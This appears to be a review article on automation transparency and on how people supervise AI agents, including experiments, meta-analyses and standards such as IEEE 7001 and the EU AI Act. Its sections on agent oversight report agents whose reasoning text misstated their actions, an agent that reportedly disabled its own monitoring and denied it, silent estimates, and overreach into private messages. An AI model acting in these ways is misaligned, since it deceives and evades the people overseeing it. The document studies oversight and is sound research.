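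Haag then looked for moderators, features of the studies that might change the size of the effect, and found that research quality was one. The effect of explanations on performance was 0.38 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.07 in those with a low risk, and −0.02 in those that raised some concerns. The last two figures do not differ reliably from zero. The weaker studies therefore probably make explanations look better than they are.

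The type of explanation made no detectable difference. The estimates were 0.06 for feature attributions, 0.17 for counterfactuals and 0.18 for examples, but they were too imprecise to rank. The confidence interval for examples ran from −0.43 to 0.80, so examples could do considerable harm or bring a large benefit.

These figures cover only overall accuracy, so they do not show whether explanations reduced misuse or disuse. Haag also excluded experiments in which each participant used several displays, a design that the Australian laboratory and Rajabiyazdi and colleagues both used. The papers came from a search in January 2023, before many people were supervising AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

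### What people see when they supervise an agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task, such as searching websites, editing files or sending email. Its operator usually has more to read than a pilot or a control-room crew, because the model can describe everything it does in ordinary language.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a fairly typical interface for an agent that uses a web browser. The interface first shows a plan that the user can edit. As the agent works, the interface lists each action with the agent's description of it, adds summaries, and shows the browser live and in screenshots. It asks for approval before any action the user could not reverse, and ends with a summary and an answer.

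*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later action. For example, a plan to "book the morning flight" looks the same whether the agent later enters the right date or the wrong one.

A request for approval concerns a specific action, but may not describe it usefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that inadequate user review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For instance, a command to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In 80 reports, users had told the agent to go ahead without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session.

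An agent's reasoning text is the easiest part of it to read, and most participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) relied mainly on this text. But the text is another output of the model, and it may not match what the model computed or what the agent did. When one participant in the study asked for a large latte, the agent put a medium one in the basket while its reasoning text described a large one. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that an agent at OpenAI weakened the system monitoring it and then denied doing so.

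### Editing plans and approving steps

People might stay better informed by taking part in an agent's work than by reading about it. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute* with 248 online participants and six everyday tasks, including a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a trip to Japan. An agent running on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than those in current agents, wrote a plan, then turned each step into an action in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

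The agent's plans were flawed in three tasks and sound in the other three. Among people who could not edit the plans, only 3 to 21 percent distrusted the flawed ones, depending on the task. Editing the plans did not make trust more accurate, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people.

That interpretation is partly right, but their measure counted trust in a plan as justified only if the plan earned top marks for quality. Reading the plan was a poor way to predict the result in both tasks. The plan for the credit card payment was flawed, yet the agent paid correctly for 78 percent of the participants who could not intervene at all, so many people who trusted that plan were right about the outcome. The travel plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, and only 6 percent of the same group got a correct trip.

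Approving the steps only raised correct results for the trip from 6 to 23 percent. Editing the plan helped a little with the currency exchange, where the agent had put two transactions into one step and could carry out only one. But some people damaged plans that had been fine. In a task about setting alarms, correct results fell from 95 to 75 percent when people could edit the plan but not the actions. Taking part also increased people's workload and did not consistently improve results across the six tasks.

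### Finding the mistake in a finished task

Few people want to watch an agent work. They would rather do something else and check the result later. Most participants in three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expected to use an agent this way. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated the youth price after failing to find it. Only three of those six participants noticed. The interface recorded the estimate, but participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

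The researchers then tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist showed which requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the summary and 65 percent with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest to use. Participants used the displays on different tasks, so the differences may not be entirely due to the design.

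People who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and one wrote that they might have done the same. But an agent can follow a sensible process and still read the wrong price, and a flowchart shows the process much more clearly than the price.

For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong.

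| | Original interface | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Both extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers, much as in the vehicle experiments. With so few people, this could be chance, and the estimated rise in confidence is also very imprecise. But people who are more confident in a wrong answer have less reason to check it again.

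The green check marks may have caused some of it. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's record, and they ticked a requirement even when the record wrongly listed it as met. Participants therefore saw only the agent's claims, presented as if someone had checked them.

### Approving actions one at a time

A request for approval is narrower and covers only whether the agent may do one particular thing. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of requesting approval. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

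One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the participant. The third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

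| | Approve every action | Model screens actions first | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The requests were clear by the standards of current agents. They described each action in plain language, including the recipient, data or amount involved, and hid the technical names behind an icon. People who judged every action spent about eight seconds on each request and still let through two fifths of the overreach.

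Setting rules gave people less protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. Yan did not establish why they approved more than the other groups. People who strongly objected to an action could choose "never" and would not see a request for it, which would raise the approval rate among those who did see one. But that cannot explain why a smaller share of overreach was blocked overall, because that share includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so their impressions would not have revealed the difference in protection.

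Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88 percent of the people who judged every action allowed that call. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake either. But roughly one in three people in the same group let the assistant read private messages it did not need, which is harder to explain in these ways.

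### Evidence that the agent did not write

In the vehicle experiments, people had a map to compare with the aid's reasons. A person supervising an agent can often make a similar comparison, because the agent acts on websites, files and accounts that keep their own records. For example, the shopping basket contained a medium latte, whatever the reasoning text described. An interface could show the basket beside the agent's explanation, or list the files that a command had changed.

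Making such records available may not be enough. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. Some failed because they watched the conversation with the agent instead of the website, and others because a reduced view of the page left out details. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) notes that most oversight tools assume people have the time and motivation for a deliberate inspection, when many have only a short and unpredictable wait while the agent works.

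Another program could do some of the searching. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a test of whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent made without telling its user, and point to evidence that the user can check. For the aquarium passes, the monitor would ideally report that the agent had estimated the youth price, and link to the page where it had looked for one. The user would not have to read the whole record, but would depend on the monitor to find the important choices.

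A designer can also measure directly whether an interface lets people catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests occasionally planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor finds them. This applies the method of the laboratory experiments to ordinary work, where nobody otherwise knows how many errors have slipped through. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, because a supervisor who reliably catches misspelled names might still miss an estimated price.

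## Why pooled results have not produced a design rule

Since 2017, researchers have published several reviews that pool the results of experiments on transparency. One finds that transparency cuts errors by a large margin, another cannot establish that it improves performance at all, and the rest fall in between. The reviews disagree partly because they combined different experiments. The bigger obstacle for a designer is that researchers tested very different displays and called all of them transparent.

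### Reviews without pooled numbers

Early reviewers judged the overall pattern of the experiments without calculating an average. In 2017, Bhaskara reviewed five studies, all with military tasks. Showing an agent's reasons generally improved operators' decisions, but adding more information sometimes made them worse. Workload and response times hardly changed. The findings on trust conflicted. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, trust rose only when the display showed what the agent was uncertain about. In one by Selkowitz and colleagues, showing the agent's reasons raised trust, but information about uncertainty did not.

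Bhaskara returned to the subject in a 2020 review with Skinner and Loft. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the review found emerging evidence that people use automation more accurately when it is more transparent, and possible evidence that they have better situation awareness. It also found a possible increase in workload, which one study had inferred from pupil size. More transparency did not reliably improve performance. The same year, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson reviewed five experiments, two of which Bhaskara's review had also covered, and judged that efforts to validate the main frameworks were incomplete or inconclusive.

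Also in 2020, Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on the SAT model outcome by outcome. Task performance sometimes improved as the model predicts, but in other cases it did not rise steadily from one transparency level to the next. Trust rose convincingly in Selkowitz's experiment, but only in some blocks of Mercado's data. Effects on workload were mostly weak and not statistically significant.

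The evidence on situation awareness was sparse. Three of the papers reported no measure of it, one found no effect, and Selkowitz and colleagues found some of the gains that the model predicts. Skraaning and colleagues call those gains small but report eta squared values, the share of the variation in scores that the display accounts for, of 0.6 to 0.7, which would be very large. The decimal point is probably misplaced, and 0.06 or 0.07 would by convention be a medium effect.

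Skraaning and colleagues concluded that it was too early to call SAT either verified or validated. Verification means checking that a display follows the model, and validation means checking that people then perform as the model predicts. Researchers cannot interpret validation results without verification, because if a "level 3" display fails to help, the model may be wrong, or the display may not have been level 3. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted the experiments to include a baseline condition, which would test the model's predictions more thoroughly than comparing one level with another.

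Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely, including studies based on any framework. They found 1,714 records in three databases for work published from 2000 to the start of 2021. They kept peer-reviewed experiments in English that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. Only 17 studies qualified, and the oldest was from 2014.

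They then grouped the studies by what the participants had to do. In six studies, people responded to an agent's proposals, and transparency tended to improve their decisions without adding workload. In five, people supervised automation and could step in. Most of those results were also favourable, but the nuclear crews supervising a start-up agent detected fewer problems, and people supervising a simple robot reported more workload. In the remaining six, people only watched, and the results showed no clear pattern.

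Grouping results by task gives a designer more information than a single overall conclusion, but the groups are small. Only five of the 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together. Some reported so few statistics that van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate averages. The reviews also share much of their evidence, because all of them include the US Army's experiments. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had used separate studies.

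### Two meta-analyses with different answers

In 2023, Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis, which converts the results of separate experiments to a common scale and averages them. According to Pharmer and colleagues, it found that transparency improved situation awareness and had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium benefit for speed. Short reports some of its effect sizes, on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

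| Effect of more transparency on | Overall | Routine tasks | Recovery after automation fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.99 means that the average person with the more transparent display made fewer errors than about 84 percent of people with the less transparent one. Few display changes could be expected to have such a large effect. But the overall figure for errors is almost the same as the figure for routine tasks, which suggests that most of the evidence came from routine tasks.

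The benefit was less than half as large when the automation failed, which is when an operator most needs help. Dependence, meaning how often people use the automation, also rose most in those cases, even though someone recovering from a failure should often rely on it less. But the figures for errors and dependence may come from different experiments, so they do not prove that people kept relying on a failed system.

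Rajabiyazdi (2023) presented a second meta-analysis, from her doctoral research in Toronto, in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. She lists the one by Sargent and colleagues as covering 81 studies, while hers included 46 experiments. To qualify, an experiment had to be a randomised controlled trial that varied how much information people received about the automation, and the participants had to face uncertainty and have something at stake.

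She also defined in advance which displays she would compare. In one type of comparison, two displays had to differ by exactly one type of information, such as the automation's status. Thirty of the experiments measured task performance, but only ten entered this analysis. She reports in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, a summary on her website, that these ten do not justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average. The abstract of her talk for TorCHI, a human-computer interaction group in Toronto, refers to "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle".

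The two meta-analyses contradict each other less than they seem to. Failing to establish a benefit from ten experiments doesn't show that none exists, and an analysis of 81 studies can detect effects that an analysis of ten would miss. The results also depend on the comparison. In Haag's meta-analysis of AI explanations, explained advice looked helpful compared with no advice, but barely helpful compared with unexplained advice.

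Rajabiyazdi acknowledged that many experiments had reported their data incompletely or selectively, and that she had not yet assessed their quality or checked for publication bias, the tendency of favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones. This bias would usually make transparency look better than it is. Overall, the experiments probably do lean towards a benefit, but its size is much less certain than a figure like −0.99 makes it seem.

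She also tried to find out where transparency helps and where it harms by dividing the ten experiments according to how many tasks people had to do and how much skill they needed. Dividing them by number of tasks produced groups of two, two and six experiments. Dividing them by skill produced groups of eight, one and one, and a group with only one experiment can't show much about the effect of skill.

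### Different displays under one label

Bhaskara sorted the displays in the five early studies into low, medium and high transparency. The medium-level displays in all five studies added the agent's reasons, but the high-level displays differed in what they added.

| Experiment | Participant's task | What "high" transparency added to the reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercado and colleagues | Choose a plan for uncrewed vehicles | What the agent was uncertain about |
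| Stowers and colleagues | Choose a plan for uncrewed vehicles | How well each plan was likely to do |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Watch a squad's robot | The predicted drain on the robot's resources |
| Wright and colleagues, 2015 | Choose a route for a team of soldiers | How the route would affect total use of resources |
| Wright and colleagues, 2016 | Guide a convoy | How old the agent's information was |

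Later researchers have used the label in other ways. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a study of automated help with judging other people's intentions, credits a similar three-level scheme to the 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft. Its high level gives an estimate of how confident the automation is in its advice, which is fairly close to Mercado's display but has little in common with a forecast of a route's fuel use.

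According to Pharmer and colleagues, the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues counted an even wider range of things as transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the aid's algorithm. In Pharmer's own experiments on ship navigation, instructions improved performance but confidence estimates did not, which suggests that the differences matter. Averaging the two results would understate the benefit of the instructions and make the confidence estimates look useful.

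### More information, or different information?

In all 17 studies reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, each display kept the information from the one before and added more. For example, the second might show the plan and reasons, and the third might add a forecast. Each step therefore changes both what people can see and how much they have to read.

If people do worse with the third display than with the second, the forecast may have misled them, or they may have had too much to read, in which case any other addition would have done the same harm. To explain the early studies, Bhaskara suggested that too much information may overwhelm the operator. But in the convoy experiment, the harm seems to have come from one ambiguous item, the age of a report. A designer who blamed quantity would shorten the display, while one who blamed the item would replace it with something clearer.

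Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the forecast both with and without the reasons. But each optional item doubles the number of possible displays, so three items make eight, and few laboratories can recruit enough reactor operators or ships' officers to test eight displays properly.

Rajabiyazdi's one-item comparisons address part of the problem, since each step adds only one type of information. But adding a forecast to a plan counts as the same kind of change as adding a confidence rating, so the result describes the effect of adding one more item of any type.

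Gegoff and colleagues point out another complication, which is that earlier experiments had combined the additional information with a recommendation, so nobody could separate their effects. They tried to do so in the experiment described earlier.

### Participants, tasks and measures

Twelve of the 17 studies used people with no expertise in the work, typically students or local residents. Only four used people whom van de Merwe and colleagues counted as experts: nuclear operators in one, airline pilots in another and car drivers in two. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Later experiments with navigators and with U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory aviators have added only a small number of professionals.

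Practice can change the result even among students. In the second of their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues gave participants three blocks of 50 missions, with the screens in varying order. The fuller screen brought no advantage in the first block, but in the third, people using it were better at telling right advice from wrong than those using the less detailed screen, with a medium-sized effect of 0.60. These comparisons involve only about 30 people on each side, so the exact figure is unreliable. But if the experiment had ended after 50 missions, the researchers might have concluded that the fuller screen was useless. Professionals who have used a display for years could benefit more than these students, or could know the system so well that the extra information is redundant.

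Nine of the 17 studies used military tasks, mostly operating drones or supporting ground troops. Two concerned cars, two civil defence, two civil aviation, one nuclear power and one robotics. An average across them therefore mainly describes military simulations. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, gives reason to expect the type of task to matter. Of the seven factors it examined, type of task had the strongest association with situation awareness, although it did not set out to assess transparency.

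The automation's reliability might also explain the mixed results, but the results of experiments that varied it are inconsistent too. Short describes two experiments, by Hussein and colleagues and by Wright and colleagues, in which the effect of transparency did not depend on reliability. In the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people made less use of an aid's correct advice when the aid was unreliable, but transparency reduced this effect. In a simulated coffee factory, Kaltenbach and Dolgov found that transparency made people's trust more sensitive to reliability. The last two results differ in direction, but both could be desirable, because people should distrust an unreliable aid and still accept its advice when it is right.

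Researchers do not agree on how to measure situation awareness, and the nine studies that measured it used four instruments. With the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops the task and asks factual questions, such as where a vehicle is heading. With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness. One experiment, on a crewed helicopter working with drones, used both. Transparency improved SAGAT scores but showed no effect on SART ratings. If the experiment had used only one of these measures, a reviewer would have recorded a success with SAGAT or a failure with SART.

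SAGAT is probably the better measure, but it can favour the fuller display if the questions are about information that only that display shows. Someone who can see a robot's predicted fuel level will answer a question about fuel more accurately than someone who cannot. This shows that the person read the display, but not whether reading it would help them supervise the robot.

### Why an average does not tell a designer what to build

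Suppose four equally large experiments each added one item to a ship's collision-avoidance display. The figures are invented, and a positive number means that navigators made better decisions.

| Item added | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Predicted passing distance | 0.60 |
| Reasons for the planned turn | 0.30 |
| The system's confidence | 0.00 |
| Age of the radar data | −0.40 |

The average is about 0.13, so a reviewer would report that transparency has a slight benefit. A designer who acted on that report might add the age of the radar data, which made decisions worse, or all four items at once, a combination nobody had tested. The predicted passing distance is the best choice, but the designer couldn't tell that from the average.

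Running more experiments of the same mixed sort would not solve this. Rajabiyazdi's slides pose the designer's question as what impact transparency would have in a new system, and she proposes to answer it with a prediction interval. The more familiar confidence interval shows how uncertain the average is. A prediction interval shows where the effect in the next system is likely to fall, and it is wider because it includes the real differences between systems:

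prediction interval = M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

M is the average effect and SE is its standard error, a measure of how precisely researchers know the average. τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across systems, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of experiments.

Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that ten experiments have an average effect of 0.30, a standard error of 0.12 and a τ of 0.35. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.54, so the average benefit is fairly secure. With ten experiments, t is about 2.31, and the prediction interval runs from −0.55 to 1.15. The next display might therefore help a great deal or do considerable harm. More experiments would reduce the standard error, but τ would stay large while researchers kept pooling different displays and tasks.

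### The case for rules about a single task

When experiments use nearly the same displays and task, their average describes something a designer could build. The experiments on the Australian vehicle task come closest to this. In their 2025 paper, Tatasciore and colleagues combined six experiments from their laboratory that compared a low-transparency screen with a high-transparency one. They gave more weight to more precise results and allowed for differences in the true effect between experiments.

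On average, the fuller screen helped people accept right advice and tell right advice from wrong better overall. It also sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. It did not help people reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the aid. Tatasciore and colleagues included their own two disappointing experiments, which makes the average more credible.

Other results from the task also favour transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues found in 2024 that transparency affected every outcome they analysed, and called this strong support for transparency as a design principle. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* again reports better accuracy, faster decisions and less workload with the more transparent screen. In that experiment, a message also told people whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully, but it did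 not make their use of the aid more accurate.

These results are consistent enough to support some advice for similar work. When someone has about half a minute to choose between two scored options, a designer should show how the aid calculated the scores, using symbols that the person can compare with the original information. The designer can expect faster decisions and better use of correct advice, but needs a separate safeguard against wrong advice, such as an independent check. This guidance is more specific than anything the broader reviews can support, and an engineer could test whether people using a new screen get these benefits.

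The advice may not apply far beyond the laboratory task. The participants were novices who were still improving when the sessions ended, and they had much less to do than someone managing real vehicles.

Small changes to the task can affect the results. The improvement in sensitivity disappeared in the first of the 2025 experiments, which had a six-second preview and mixed the two screens. In the second, Tatasciore and colleagues removed the preview and separated the screens, and the result was closer to the earlier ones. They changed several things at once, so they cannot be sure which one mattered.

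A designer in another field would need a similar series of experiments on that field's work. For ships, the test with 34 navigators could be the first in that series, if later experiments kept the same radar display and traffic situations and changed one item at a time.

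## What existing standards require and what they leave open

Several transparency standards and rules already exist. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a standard in 2022, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) followed in November 2025. The European Union has a law that requires some AI systems to be transparent, and in 2026 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a code for autonomous ships that includes two headings on transparency. But a designer could read all of these documents and still not know what a radar display should show when a ship is about to turn.

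### What a usable norm has to settle

A design norm is an agreed requirement specific enough for a designer to follow and a reviewer to check. A norm for an operator's display must specify which automation it covers, what to show, to whom, when, in what form, and how to check that the display worked.

For example, a hypothetical rule for the ship described earlier might cover any system that changes a ship's course by itself to avoid a collision. It could require the system to show the navigator on watch the planned track and predicted passing distance on the radar picture at least three minutes before the turn. To approve a display, a reviewer would watch qualified navigators use it in a simulator where some planned turns were unsafe. Nine out of ten navigators would have to catch those turns in time.

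The numbers are arbitrary, but a supplier could build a display from this rule, and two reviewers would probably agree on whether it passed. The simulator trial is the expensive part, but it is needed to test whether navigators will notice a bad planned track. A reviewer can check within a minute only that the track is on the screen. In the Australian vehicle experiments, people missed many of the aid's mistakes even when the fuller screen showed everything they needed to catch them.

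A norm that settles all of this can still be bad. A rule requiring every display to show the age of its data would be easy to follow and check, but in the convoy experiment, showing that information made decisions worse.

### IEEE 7001 and its five audiences

IEEE (2022) says its standard 7001 sets "measurable, testable levels of transparency". The standard covers any system that can make decisions by itself in response to data, from a robot vacuum cleaner to software that scores loan applications. In *IEEE P7001* (2021), Winfield and colleagues explain the draft standard, which they helped write. They define transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision or action, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. Both a printed manual and a screen can therefore provide transparency.

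The standard has a separate 0-to-5 scale for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield and colleagues reason that these groups need different information. Someone passing a robot in a corridor may only need to know that it is a robot, while an investigator needs a record of what it did.

*Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) lists the levels for users. The last column of this table applies them to a ship's collision-avoidance system, which is not an example from the standard.

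| Level | What the user gets | On a ship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Little or no transparency | Nothing |
| 1 | Accessible information about scenarios and general principles of operation | A manual that explains how the system handles head-on encounters |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulator lesson |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity | A button that explains the last turn |
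| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of its activity in a given situation | A way to find out what it would do if a ferry crossed ahead |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A running account of its plans, fuller when the navigator has time |

Levels 1 and 2 mostly help people before they start work. Level 3, as Winfield and colleagues describe it, is a "why did you just do that?" function that the user must activate, so it is of little use to someone who has not noticed a problem. The captain of the China Airlines 747 would not have activated it, because he did not know that the autopilot was doing anything unusual. Only level 5 resembles the live displays that human factors researchers have tested, and the 2021 paper's version for robots left that level undefined.

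The drafters deliberately set the higher levels beyond what most systems could do in 2021. Language models have since made it easy for a machine to answer "why" questions in ordinary language. But only honest information counts under the standard, and a model's fluent account of its own action may be false. For example, one agent ordered a medium latte and then described a large one. It is now much easier for a developer to add a feature that appears to meet level 3 than for a reviewer to establish that its answers are true.

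The levels for accident investigators are more concrete, and an engineer could start work from them. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of the robot's sensor inputs, the commands it received and what it did. Level 3 adds its high-level decisions and a standard format, and level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions. The standard is most specific for these investigators and much less so for the person who might prevent an accident.

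### A robot cleaner for hospitals

A company can use IEEE 7001 to specify a new system or to assess an existing one. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the first use with nextVac, a fictional maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell one to hospitals and care homes.

The company begins by visiting these places and talking to healthcare staff, cleaning contractors and managers. It then chooses a level of transparency for each of the five groups and writes an initial product specification. An ethical risk assessment, which follows a British standard called BS 8611, may reveal problems that send the company back to revise the design. The outcome might look like this:

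| Group | Level | What nextVac has to provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 1 and 2 | A full manual and an interactive online guide |
| Public and bystanders | 1 and 2 | Lights and sounds that indicate what the robot is doing, cues that show where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, evidence of how the company validated the robot, and a simulation of it |
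| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes the robot's high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Quality certification, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and audit trails |

The company also records why it did not choose higher levels. It decides against a "why" function because lights and sounds can indicate the robot's few behaviours. Recording these reasons is sensible because it makes designers justify what they leave out. The specification also leads to engineering work, such as fitting a data logger.

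The specification does not settle the design of the lights and sounds. A nurse who sees a flashing amber light might not know whether the robot is waiting for her to move or has lost its way. Another company could use the same light to mean that the dust container is full, and both robots would meet the specification.

A reviewer assesses an existing product by looking for evidence of each feature. Winfield and colleagues do this for RoboTED, an imaginary talking teddy bear. The bear comes with a manual and an interactive guide, so it reaches levels 1 and 2 for users. It announces that it is a robot when it wakes up, which earns level 1 for the public. The manual warns parents that a child may come to believe the bear cares about them, but the assessment does not test whether parents understood it.

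A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so a robot with a suitable manual could qualify. Winfield and colleagues warn that a statement of compliance alone would be misleading, and they say a company should report the level for each group. They expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels, but the standard doesn't set those levels, which depend on the risk assessment. A buyer or regulator who wanted a guarantee would have to specify the group and the level.

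### Has anyone adopted it?

The evidence is thin. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build automated systems and interviewed 22 of them. Most respondents thought transparency was important, and 23 of the 36 who answered the question thought it was difficult to design. But 18 of the 22 interviewees used no standards when designing the parts of a system that users see. Ten interviewees either did not seem to know what an official standard was or gave the EU's data protection law as an example.

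The researchers then showed each interviewee one of the first three user levels and one of two scenarios from the standard. One scenario was about a video website that moderates content, and the other a company that scores loan applicants. Only four interviewees found the level they saw appropriate. Half found it appropriate under certain conditions, and about a third did not find it appropriate.

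One participant, a software engineer with 30 years' experience, could not tell whether a design would meet level 1, because the description did not cover who the users were, what they needed to know or how they would prefer to learn it. Another participant wondered how detailed a level 3 explanation should be. These comments are more damaging than the low level of awareness, because an experienced engineer should be able to tell whether a design meets a standard that is presented as testable.

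The interviews took place in late 2021, before IEEE published the final version, so they cannot show how many companies use it now. Thirteen of the 22 interviewees worked in France, many of them at small companies, and they built things like games, hiring tools and financial software. Engineers who design aircraft or reactors work with standards every day and might have answered differently.

*Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment with a service robot whose "transparent" version followed IEEE 7001. That version gave people more information, supported by gestures and by signs in the room. The experiment shows that a team could build from the standard, though another team might have built something quite different.

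### ISO/IEC 12792, a vocabulary for disclosure

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) has the more modest purpose of organising the kinds of information that someone might disclose about an AI system. It defines each kind and explains why it matters to different people. If a hospital requires a supplier to state a system's "functional limitations", both can use the taxonomy's definition.

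The list has four levels. The context level covers a system's effects on society and the environment. The system level covers the system's intended purposes, capabilities, limitations and precluded uses. The model level covers how the system works internally, and the dataset level covers where the data came from and how the developers prepared it.

Most of this information belongs in documents that people read before they buy, approve or audit a system. "Human factors" is one heading among the technical characteristics, and it shares a page with programming interfaces, deployment methods and configuration management. The dataset level takes up about eight pages. Page counts are a crude measure of importance, but these suggest that the standard's main readers are not pilots or control-room crews.

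A designer can still use the taxonomy as a checklist of facts to gather, because a system's limitations can't be displayed until someone has written them down. The standard's stated aims also include serving as a basis for standards for particular industries, technologies and regions, which could include requirements for displays. It is only a year old, so it is too early to expect much evidence of its use.

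### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has legal force, which the two technical standards lack on their own. Its strictest design rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants or helps keep the electricity supply safe. Articles 13 and 14 are the most relevant to operators.

Article 13 requires a provider, usually the company that develops a system, to make the system's operation transparent enough for "deployers" to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system in their work. The provider has to supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight, and much of this could go in a manual.

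Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its human-machine interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate to the system, those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

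These are good aims, and unlike most of the levels in IEEE 7001, they describe what a person should be able to do rather than a feature the system should have. But Article 14 does not specify which anomalies a display should reveal or how often an operator has to catch them. A provider might add an explanation to each recommendation and present it as a remedy for automation bias. The experiments on recommendations suggest that a reviewer should ask for a test before accepting this claim, because explanations often led people to agree with the system more without catching more errors.

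Detailed technical standards are supposed to fill the gap. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume its system meets the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards for high-risk systems. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

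EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because of this delay. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include recruitment and electricity supply. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Even then, the Act leaves aircraft and marine equipment largely to their own regulators, so Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to an autopilot or a ship's collision-avoidance system.

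### Guidelines for nuclear control rooms

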